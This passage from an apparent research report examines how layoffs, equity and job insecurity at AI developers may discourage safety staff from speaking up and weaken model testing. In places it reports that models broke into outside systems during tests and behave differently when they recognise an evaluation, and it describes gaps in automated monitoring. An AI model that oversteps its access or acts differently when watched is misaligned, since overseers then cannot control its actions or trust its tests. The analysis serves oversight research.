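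Layoffs could make employees more likely to lose their jobs for raising safety concerns, since a manager can include a critic among the cuts. This is an inference from how layoffs work elsewhere, and no case at an AI developer clearly shows it.

Equity may also discourage complaints from people whose jobs are secure. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests that staff may censor themselves in front of outside reviewers because all employees gain when the company's value rises. If a researcher with $2 million in shares gave a warning that delayed a release, and the shares fell by 1%, she would lose $20,000 and her colleagues would lose money too. Staff may also worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement, or about creating evidence that could be used in court to show that the company knew of a danger and did nothing.

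The formula leaves out some risks of speaking up. A manager can give a critic duller work without dismissing her, and critics who go public may face personal attacks. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes social media users "exposing" former employees who warn about AI, with industry insiders helping to spread the accusations.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to disparage the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance there and resigned in April 2024, said it was clear from the paperwork that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he refused.

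Vested equity is pay that an employee has already earned. A researcher with $1 million of vested shares who refused to sign would have faced losing all of them, whereas an ordinary complaint carries only a small chance of a loss. Kokotajlo and his wife decided that his freedom to speak was worth more than the shares, and he did not sign.

OpenAI promised to change the terms after the news site Vox reported on them. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, objected that the company had said only that it did not intend to enforce them. A year later, *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) reported that OpenAI had removed the terms. It also describes a July 2024 complaint by OpenAI employees to the US financial regulator, which alleged that OpenAI had made staff give up whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before giving confidential information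 to federal authorities. The complaint was still unresolved in June 2025.

The agreements are the clearest documented case of an AI developer attaching a financial penalty to criticism. They do not show how many people kept quiet because of them, since an employee with nothing to criticise would have signed as readily as one who was afraid to speak out.

### The "right to warn" letter

In June 2024, shortly after the exit agreements became public, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop penalising criticism about risks, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies to support open criticism and not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks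 after other routes had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the dangers were not yet illegal.

All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Only one of the seven named signatories, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, was then working at one of the companies concerned, and he said he had nothing in particular to warn about. Fear of retaliation among current staff would explain this pattern, though a few may just have wanted to avoid publicity.

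The signatories revealed few details. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in a *New York Times* article was about Microsoft, which some employees believed had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied doing so. The signatories may have known more but felt bound by confidentiality agreements, or may have been worried mainly about the future.

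Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, thought the letter was a mistake. He argued that staff had always been free to talk publicly about the dangers of AI, with the support of the companies' leaders, as long as they did not share confidential information. He feared that the companies would stop trusting safety staff if those staff could publish secrets whenever they judged it right. He also pointed out that some disclosures could themselves be dangerous.

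People can disagree about what counts as sharing confidential information under Achiam's rule. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, in April 2024 over such a disagreement. By his account, he had earlier received an official warning for giving the board a memo about poor security, and the company fired him for leaking, mainly because he had shared a planning document with outside researchers. He said he had removed the confidential parts first, and that the company told him he would have received only a warning if he had not written the memo. He also turned down nearly $1 million of equity rather than sign the exit agreement. OpenAI had not publicly answered his account when thezvi retold it more than a week later.

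### Three dismissals in October 2026

A similar dispute broke out when OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on 1 October 2026. A week later the three published a letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI, and the company replied the next day.

According to CBS News, OpenAI said a "thorough investigation" had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told NPR that each researcher had violated policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader strongly agreed with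 the recommendations in the researchers' letter and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

Each of the three gave a different account of what had happened:

- Korbak was the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He said that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing.
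- Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said that OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property and said he had kept his managers informed.
- Wang said that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it had not done so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she said, she told the executive within minutes.

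In their published letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also denied leaking information to the press about model designs that would be harder to monitor. They said the leak had harmed their own work. Balesni called the firings "pretextual".

Both sides' accounts may be partly true. The rules for the METR investigation were still developing while it was under way, according to the letter, so Korbak could have followed his team's working norms and still broken a written policy. Someone whose job is to share information with outsiders also has more opportunities to share too much.

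OpenAI has published no evidence of the alleged breaches. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct without giving specific reasons. OpenAI may have legitimate reasons to keep personnel matters private, but outsiders cannot check its account. The best test would be whether it kept other employees who had handled information in the same way but had not criticised the company or worked with outside safety groups. If it did, that would be good evidence that the alleged misconduct was a pretext for the firings.

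### How unclear rules can silence people

The three people OpenAI fired said that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. This could be true even if the firings were justified, because staff may not know what the three did wrong. Korbak and colleagues write that if conduct that was normal last month can now get someone fired, everyone is "left guessing where the line is".

Suppose OpenAI fired someone for telling an outside group how the company had trained an unreleased model, but told other employees only that a colleague had mishandled "sensitive information". They may then avoid any subject that could count as sensitive, including much of what an evaluator most needs to hear, such as how a new model behaves in tests or why it has become harder to monitor. If OpenAI explained what the person had disclosed, employees could avoid that subject and keep discussing everything else.

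Unclear rules also raise the expected financial loss from speaking up. If the researcher with $2.2 million at stake used to think that a frank conversation with METR added one percentage point to her chance of losing her job, her expected loss was $22,000. If the dismissals lead her to think it adds five points, her expected loss is $110,000, even if the company is no more likely to punish her than before. A clear explanation of the dismissals could lower her estimate of the risk. The three dismissed employees asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside organisations, which would help whether or not their firings were fair.

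A company needs some rules on sensitive information, since a careless disclosure could help someone steal or copy a dangerous model. But it is hard to write them narrowly enough that a cautious person can still report a problem.

The claim that OpenAI's staff are now afraid is based on statements by three former employees who have a dispute with the company. They may well have heard it from friends who still work there. But nobody has published a comparison of how freely staff spoke before and after the dismissals.

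Researchers could survey the same employees anonymously several times, asking whether they would take a serious concern to a manager or an outside evaluator. Comparing OpenAI with other developers over the same months would help rule out other explanations, such as bad news about AI in general. The comparison could still underestimate the effect if the dismissals also frightened people at other companies.

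### Staff who speak openly

Employees of AI developers criticise their industry in public far more than the workers in most safety research could. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,000 staff of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that called for slower development of the most advanced AI. The three dismissed researchers say that 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI. A workforce in which hundreds of people sign such a letter is unlikely to be too frightened to discuss safety at all.

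The petition is weaker evidence of how freely staff report particular problems. A manager can punish one person much more easily than 394. The signatories also asked for a change across the industry, which is less personal than telling a manager that her model is unsafe to release. They signed in July, about two months before the dismissals, so the petition does not show that staff felt equally free to speak in October.

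Current employees also speak out individually. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) discusses an interview with Tao Lin, a researcher on Anthropic's safeguards team, who expects AI to make nearly everyone permanently unemployable. Lin said that people "should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI". Evidently some Anthropic employees feel able to say such things. But an employer may tolerate employees predicting that the whole industry will cause upheaval and still punish them for disclosing that their own team skipped a test.

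Some people have given up large sums to leave or to speak out. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, no shares vest at Anthropic until an employee has stayed six months, so he received none. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, which may have made the loss easier to bear. Other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly at Google, had worked for their employers for years and had presumably received their shares.

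These cases show that equity does not silence everyone, but they reveal little about the people who stay. If 100 employees have serious concerns and two of them resign publicly, outsiders will see the same two resignations whether the other 98 are all arguing openly with their managers or all staying silent.

The people who leave also differ from most of their colleagues, and may have more savings, fewer dependants, stronger convictions or better offers elsewhere. If the staff most willing to speak keep resigning, the remaining staff will on average be less willing, even though nobody has become more afraid. A series of public resignations could therefore make a company look open to criticism while leaving it with fewer people who raise concerns.

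An employee may resign over safety even if the company has not ignored a warning. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners and that models were becoming harder to monitor.

### Surveys of AI staff

Surveys should be more informative than resignations, because only people who still work at AI developers can say whether they keep quiet. The most dramatic figures come from a Movchan Agency survey, reported in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026). In it, 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity or vesting.

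If blacklisting is a real danger, researchers may find it harder to get another job than the competition for their skills suggests. Pay lost while searching would then be a larger part of what they risk by raising concerns. The 40% who feared for their equity also fit the idea that owning shares can discourage people from speaking up even when they could easily find other work.

But the 82% deserves little weight as an estimate for leading developers. "AI workers" could include people who add chatbots to shopping sites, and applying the result to OpenAI or Anthropic would require knowing how many people answered and how the agency recruited them. The question also covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so someone who once let an exaggerated sales claim pass would count as having stayed silent, just like someone who hid a dangerous test result. There is also no comparison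 with other professions, where many people have probably stayed silent in a meeting too.

Interviews give more detail but cannot show how common the problem is. Alessia Vlasceanu interviewed AI engineers for a study described in the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI*. She found that they knew and cared about ethical risks but worked in organisations where "raising concerns costs you professionally". She does not think more training for individual engineers would solve this.

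Even a well-designed staff survey may miss concerns that people are reluctant to write down. Levin (2026), in *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns*, studied a management consulting firm where employees rated several topics in a survey and then discussed the same topics with an AI interviewer. Of 44 first sessions, between 20% and 41% included a favourable rating followed by a serious concern about the same topic, depending on how high a rating counted as favourable. Employees also softened their criticism. AI developers are a different kind of company, but if their staff behave similarly, a developer could get excellent scores for openness and still not hear about important problems.

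### Do staff know where to report a concern?

AI developers say they have internal channels for concerns and forbid retaliation. In April 2024, for example, OpenAI introduced an "Integrity Line" that lets employees report concerns anonymously at any hour. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns covers AI safety and prohibits retaliation.

An outside review, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), gives OpenAI's safety framework a score of 25% for a culture of speaking up, because the framework refers to the company's policy on raising concerns but does not itself guarantee anonymity or protection from retaliation. The score is based on that document alone, so it does not measure how OpenAI treats people who complain.

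A reporting channel is useful only if employees know about it and trust it. Wilson and colleagues cite an anonymous survey in which AI employees either did not know where to report concerns or feared retaliation for reporting them. They quote a few answers but leave the numbers for a later publication. One respondent thought official reports were more likely to lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" than to dismissal. Another knew of no way to report to the government and believed doing so would break a confidentiality agreement.

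The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people who report problems at AI companies, interviewed current and former staff. Many did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting channels, according to AIWI's *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*. One found it "uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Asking a manager how to report a problem reveals that the employee may have one to report.

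These two sources should not count as independent confirmation, because AIWI, under its earlier name, helped produce the report by Wilson and colleagues, and both sources quote the same employee on subtle consequences. People with a grievance may also be more willing than their colleagues to talk to an organisation that supports whistleblowers.

When AIWI launched its campaign in 2025, five of the six companies it examined had not published their whistleblowing policies. The sixth, OpenAI, had published its policy after criticism of its exit agreements. Some companies have since become more open, but Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one responded to AIWI's campaign among its employees with a legal demand to stop. An employee who heard about that demand might reasonably wonder how the company would treat a complaint from her.

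AIWI and Coventry University are running a more useful survey. They invited employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to anonymously answer questions about barriers to speaking up and how their companies handle concerns. To keep out impostors, they recruit through channels that help confirm where people work, ask questions that only insiders could answer, and look for contradictory responses.

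The survey will still be voluntary. The most frightened employees may stay away, while those with complaints may be especially keen to answer, so the result could be wrong in either direction. Respondents also do not have to name their employer, and AIWI does not intend to compare companies. This will make it hard to tell whether people are more afraid at a company that has just cut jobs or dismissed a critic, unless the organisers ask enough people to name their employer and repeat the survey after such events.

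## Testing models with fewer people, less time or less security

A tester who is rushed or afraid of losing her job can make an evaluation much weaker without breaking a written rule. Staff cuts and job insecurity could therefore weaken the testing of AI models, but nobody has shown that they have. The direct evidence consists of reports that OpenAI shortened its testing in 2025, an essay by an OpenAI safety employee who resigned in 2026, and METR's critical review of Anthropic's methods.

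The research on rule-following applies only partly to model testing, because evaluation rules leave so many decisions to the tester. The drop in work quality in Probst's layoff experiment is a closer parallel to testing than the broken safety rules are. The loss of people who check work is more directly relevant, because testing is a form of checking. A team that loses half its members also loses half its testing hours, unless something else makes up the difference.

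### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model could break into a well-defended company network. The tester first chooses practice networks for the model to attack, and she should include some that differ from anything in earlier tests. She can reuse last year's networks if she is short of time, or leave out the kind she thinks the model is most likely to break into if she is afraid of causing a delay. A safety framework can require a cybersecurity test without specifying which networks to use.

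Managers can narrow a tester's choice of what to look for before she starts. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in its framework. A tester could then have stopped looking for this danger without breaking the framework's rules.

She also has to make sure the practice networks are cut off from the internet. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that Claude models had got into real organisations' systems during four cybersecurity tests, because a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the first three incidents partly to a failure of operational security and partly to the models' own behaviour. Someone with time to check the connection might have caught the mistake,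 though fully staffed teams make such mistakes too.

Next, the tester has to draw out the model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation. A model may fail when it has one hour and a simple instruction, but succeed when it has ten hours, software for scanning networks and advice on how to recover from errors. A tester who stops after the first attempt can truthfully report that the model failed. But a failed attack is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability unless the tester tried hard to make it succeed, and a reader of her report cannot easily tell how hard she tried. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that the company's models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.

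### How many runs are enough

The tester then decides how many times the model should attempt the attack. If the attempts are independent, her chance of seeing at least one success is:

chance of seeing it = 1 − (1 − success rate)^(number of runs)

| How often the attack succeeds | 100 runs | 20 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of runs | 99.4% | 64% | 40% |
| 1% of runs | 63% | 18% | 10% |
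| 0.1% of runs | 10% | 2% | 1% |

If the attack works in 5% of runs, a tester who does 100 runs will almost certainly see it. With 20 runs, she has about a one in three chance of missing it, and with 10 she will probably miss it. The attack is still dangerous at that rate, because a criminal can keep trying.

After 20 runs with no successful attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That upper limit falls to about 3% after 100 runs without a success.

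A person or program also has to read the record of each run and recognise what happened. Suppose the problem is subtle, and a tired tester notices it only half the time it appears. Her chance of finding it in 20 runs falls from 64% to 40%, about the same as reading ten runs perfectly. With 100 runs, her chance would still be 92%, so more runs can partly make up for careless reading.

The number of runs can also be misleading, because the formula assumes that every run has the same chance of revealing the danger. For example, a model might break into one of ten practice networks half the time and never into the others, giving an average success rate of 5%. A tester who picks five networks at random and runs the model 20 times on each, for 100 runs in total, has only a 50% chance of finding the problem, because she may have left out the vulnerable network. If she runs it twice on each of the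 ten networks, she has a 75% chance with only 20 runs.

Computers can carry out the test runs, so a smaller team mainly has less time for inventing varied tasks, reading the records and following up odd results. A report that gives only the number of runs would not show this.

Time pressure and job insecurity would probably weaken a test in different ways. A tester with too little time might do fewer runs, which readers can see if the report gives the number. If insecure workers do put their effort where managers will notice it, a tester who fears for her job might do all the planned runs but put less effort into eliciting the model's capabilities. Requiring a minimum number of runs would then help with time pressure but do little about the effects of job insecurity.

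### Judging the results

In one run, the test software crashes just as the model reaches the last machine on the network. The tester can count the run as a success or a failure, or repair the software and repeat the test. Repeating it may take a day and could produce a result that delays the release. The tester can count the run as a failure without breaking any rule, since the model did not finish.

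Even experts with plenty of information can find results hard to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR saw extensive internal data, but much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. When evidence is this ambiguous, a tester who fears for her job could sincerely come to believe the interpretation her manager prefers.

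She then has to compare the result with the threshold in the safety framework, and competent people can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed even when they agree about the danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this kind of risk.

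Imprecise measurements give testers even more discretion. In early 2026, METR estimated the length of the software tasks a leading model could complete. The 95% confidence interval ran from 6 to 98 hours because most of the test tasks were too easy for the model. If a framework had set a threshold at 40 hours, a tester could have defended placing the model above or below it.

A threshold also puts less pressure on managers if crossing it does not commit them to anything. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, objected that the third version of its safety policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were under control. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility lets a company ignore a threshold that turns out to be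 badly chosen, but it also leaves more to the judgement of people whose jobs may depend on the decision.

Finally, the tester writes her report, where she can describe the crashed run on the first page or leave it to an appendix. She can write that she found "no clear evidence" of a dangerous ability without saying how little she looked for it. A second reader may notice such gaps. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, and found weak reasoning in places. In May, METR (2026) explained that it had also updated its review of Anthropic's February report on automated research because the company planned to change the public version. A colleague with a free week could do some of this reviewing inside the company, but a second reading is easy to drop when a deadline is close.

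### How testing differs from factory work

Poor testing does not show up in an injury count, and a poor evaluation can end the same way as a good one, with a report that the tester found nothing dangerous. Managers who halve a testing team may see it report as many problems as before, or fewer, and conclude that they had too many testers.

The harm may be discovered late and may affect people outside the company. One of the four Claude break-ins happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not discover it until August. It affected an outside organisation, so no Anthropic employee had an injury or loss to report.

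Careful testing can also be far more expensive for the company than a factory worker's caution. A poultry worker who follows every safety step may process slightly fewer birds an hour. If a new model would earn $20 million a day (an invented figure), two more weeks of testing would delay $280 million in revenue. The tester who asks for those two weeks knows that this is more than her whole team earns in a year.

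Bad test results sometimes stop a release. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of a new Astra model around the start of October 2026 after the model failed the company's own safety tests. This case is evidence that commercial pressure does not always override safety test results, but one case cannot show how often testers miss a problem or play it down.

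Many AI testers also chose the work because they worry about what AI could do. They may care more about finding a flaw than a typical factory worker cares about filling in a safety form, and this could keep their testing thorough even when they feel insecure about their jobs. No study has measured how much this motivation helps.

### Shortened testing at OpenAI

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had greatly reduced the time and resources it spent on safety testing. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious,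 not less".

Several outlets repeated the story, including Semafor, where *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) described a cut from months to days. They all relied on the same newspaper report, so they are not independent confirmation. Still, accounts from eight people are much better evidence than an account from one, and at least one of the eight was apparently doing the testing at the time.

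One week is about a twenty-sixth of six months, but the quality of testing need not have fallen nearly as much. Testers can reuse tasks from earlier models, computers can do many runs at once, and a model that differs little from its predecessor may need less study. Steps that depend on someone having a new idea, such as elicitation and the design of unfamiliar tasks, are the most likely to suffer. However, the *Financial Times*' sources said that testing had become less thorough.

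The report attributed the reduced testing to competition, as OpenAI was hurrying to release new models before its rivals. It did not cite layoffs or fear for jobs as a cause. The case shows that a developer can test less without cutting staff, which makes it harder to blame job cuts for poor testing elsewhere.

### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He explained his resignation in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026, writing that his colleagues worked hard and tried to make good choices, but that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and was not taking enough care.

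Robinson argued that AI developers should learn from nuclear power plants, which plan slowly and have layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI instead looks for problems as it releases its products and then improves its safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that they were growing as AI became more capable. His example was the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

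Backup safeguards are especially vulnerable to cost-cutting. If two people check the same test environment and the second rarely finds anything, a manager may think the second job is unnecessary. But the second person is valuable mainly when the first makes a mistake, which may not happen for a long time.

Robinson also wrote that after three and a half years he was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees. If so, few of his colleagues had been there for the company's earlier tests and near misses. Rapid hiring would produce this even if nobody left, so it is not evidence of high turnover.

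Robinson worked on these reports for years, so he probably knew a lot about how OpenAI tested its models. But he described the company's culture in general and did not compare a well-staffed evaluation with a poorly staffed one. He blamed the pace of work, and press reports did not connect his departure with the dismissal of three safety researchers the same week. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring.

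### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody intended. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

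If METR is right, Anthropic could reach the same conclusion even after its models became more dangerous. A test that gives the right answer only because the model is weak will become less reliable as models improve.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, so they are less likely to have softened their criticism to please the company.

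Anthropic has also disclosed specific lapses. The commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several, including one in which AI agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions. Layoffs are an unlikely explanation for these lapses or for the problems METR criticized, because Anthropic was growing quickly, though a growing company can still have too few testers.

None of this evidence shows that job cuts or job insecurity made a test worse. To find out, researchers would need to know how many people and hours went into each model's evaluation, and compare models tested before and after a cut. OpenAI's reported break-up of its preparedness team could allow this comparison if the company published those figures. Without them, a less detailed safety report might only mean that the later model needed less testing.

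### Can AI do the checking instead?

A developer could lay off testers and still check its models more thoroughly than before, because AI systems now do much of the testing and monitoring. After Anthropic discovered the fourth break-in, it searched about 481 million transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did). A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. Spending one minute on each of these would take a person about 77 years of full-time work. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

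An automated reader can make up for missing most successful attacks by reading many more runs. If an attack works in 5% of runs, as in the earlier example, a team that reads 100 runs and recognises 80% of the successful attacks has a 98% chance of finding at least one. An automated reader that recognises only 2% of them but reads 10,000 runs is almost certain to find one.

This calculation holds only if the automated reader misses attacks at random. If it always overlooks a particular kind of attack, it will find none of that kind, however many runs it checks. So whether AI can replace testers depends more on whether it repeats the same mistakes than on how many it makes.

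Anthropic's first search for break-ins had a gap of this kind. In July 2026 the company used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It relied on the agent because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, including the one with the January break-in. Anthropic found the set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Searching the original 141,000 transcripts again, however carefully, would not have revealed the problem.

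The later search of 481 million transcripts was also mostly automated, so better automation helped close the gap. But the search came after Anthropic had learned from preparations for an outside review that it needed to look more widely.

Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic runs automated audits of its models' behaviour and uses AI to judge whether a model noticed the test and let this affect a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the AI judged this to have happened in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic says little about how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

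If Mythos 5.2 behaves better when it recognises a test, the audits make it look safer than it is. Running more of them, or hiring more people to run similar tests, would repeat the error. The developer would need tests that the model cannot distinguish from real use, and a person would have to design them or check that an AI had designed them well.

Automated monitoring inside companies is also imperfect. Examples that Anthropic left out of its public risk report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who knows only that a company monitors millions of transcripts could easily overestimate how much the monitoring catches.

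The objection is partly right, because AI can take over much of the routine testing and sorting. But a company still needs people who notice when part of the evidence is missing. AI may also take over some of that work, since Anthropic's risk report already includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment.

Authority is harder to replace. Claude can point out a weak argument, but a person still has to decide whether to delay a launch and accept the consequences. An automated warning may also be easier to dismiss than one from a respected colleague who will defend it in a meeting, though nobody has tested this at AI developers.

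More automated checking can also create more work for the people who remain. Suppose Claude had passed the most worrying one in 10,000 of the 9.2 million flagged transcripts to a person for a decision. Reviewing those 920 transcripts at 20 minutes each would take about 307 hours. Four people could finish in about two weeks, but one person would need nearly eight. If the release were three weeks away, laying off three of the four would leave more than half of the transcripts unread, even though the automated search worked as well as before.

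## Measures that protect safety practice during job cuts

Four measures could protect safety practice when an AI developer cuts jobs: reviewing the cut beforehand, letting people report problems confidentially, outlawing retaliation, and bringing in outside evaluators. The evidence is strongest for laws against retaliation, because serious accidents fell in American states that made it expensive to fire workers for complaining. The other three rest mostly on accident investigations and long practice in other industries. Some AI staff now have legal protection, and OpenAI and Anthropic have given outside evaluators access, though OpenAI has given much less than it promised.

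### Reviewing a cut before making it

Reviewing planned job cuts can stop a company from losing the people who check its work or know its systems best. In 2003 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published advice for sites such as oil rigs and chemical plants, where one accident can kill many people. HSE's *Organisational change and major accident hazards* covers downsizing, mergers, outsourcing and new reporting lines. HSE had found that companies often examined such changes less thoroughly than changes to their equipment.

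One of its examples is a 1992 fire that killed five people at the Hickson & Welch chemical works while workers were cleaning a vessel. After a reorganisation, inexperienced team leaders had arranged the cleaning, and their manager was overworked.

HSE advises companies to start by listing everyone whose work affects safety, each task they do and how long it takes. The list should include occasional duties, such as responding to an emergency. The company then gives each task to someone in the new organisation, checks that the person has the skills, and adds up the workload.

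Suppose an AI developer wants to lay off Ben and Chloe from a team of six testers, who each work 40 hours a week.

| Task | Hours a week | Who does it now | Who would do it after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing new tests | 60 | Ana and Ben | Ana |
| Running tests | 50 | Chloe and Dev | Dev |
| Reading the records of test runs | 80 | Ella and Farid | Ella and Farid |
| Responding to urgent alerts | 20 | Chloe | Dev |
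| Checking that tests are cut off from the internet | 10 | Ben | Nobody |

Dev would have 70 hours of work a week and Ana 60. Nobody would check the internet connection, perhaps because Ben had taken on that job and nobody had written it down. HSE warns that companies easily lose such informal knowledge unless they ask the people who do the work. The developer could now automate some tasks, keep Ben or Chloe, or openly drop some of the tests.

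The next step is to test the new arrangement against realistic emergencies, because a team large enough for an ordinary week may be too small for an emergency. If a model escaped its test environment and Dev and Ella had to investigate full time, Ana and Farid would have 80 hours a week to do most of the team's 220 hours of work. The company should decide beforehand whether it would then delay a release or borrow people from another team.

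HSE also advises companies to set conditions for going ahead with a change, and to be ready to reverse it if it proves dangerous. They should start measuring before the change to have a baseline, and continue afterwards, since problems may take six months to a year to appear. Chemical plants can track overtime and overdue maintenance, and an AI developer could track how many deliberately planted flaws its testers find.

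Suppose the testers find 80% of planted flaws on average before the cut, and the company agrees to reverse the cut if they find fewer than six of ten planted flaws in a later test. If the testers are as good as before, there is a 3% chance that bad luck will trigger a reversal. If they now find only half of the flaws on average, the chance of a reversal is 62%. Planting more flaws would make the test more reliable.

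A layoff is harder to reverse than a change to a machine, because Ben may have joined a rival by the time the results are known. It would be safer to run a month's trial in which the four remaining testers do the work alone while Ben and Chloe stay on the payroll. But a trial prolongs the uncertainty, which HSE says companies should keep short. Telling Ben and Chloe at the start that they will leave, and paying them through the trial, would at least spare the other four a month of wondering whether they will lose their jobs.

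Managers who need to save money are poor judges of whether a cut is safe, so HSE recommends that independent experts review the plan. This is only advice for most industries, but British nuclear sites have a stricter rule, Licence Condition 36. As HSE described it in 2003, a site's operator had to control any change to its organisation or resources that could affect safety. For the most significant changes, the operator needed the regulator's agreement first and had to show in writing that it would keep the risks under control during and after the change.

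The evidence for these reviews comes from individual accidents, and nobody seems to have compared accident rates at similar sites with and without reviews. At Texas City, BP's own reviewers had asked for a second operator during startups, but managers ignored the request. A review achieves little if managers can ignore it, which is a good reason to give someone outside the chain of command the power to stop a job cut.

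No leading AI developer appears to have published a rule that requires such a review. After OpenAI reportedly broke up its preparedness team, it said who led its work on each main risk. That resembles the first step of HSE's method, but it does not show whether those people have enough time to do the work.

### Reporting problems without giving a name to the boss

Even a well-staffed team can miss a danger if the person who notices it is afraid to say so. American aviation has dealt with this since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Anyone, including pilots, mechanics, cabin crew and air traffic controllers, can use it to report hazards and their own mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, provides most of the funding, according to SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, but NASA runs the system as an independent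 third party.

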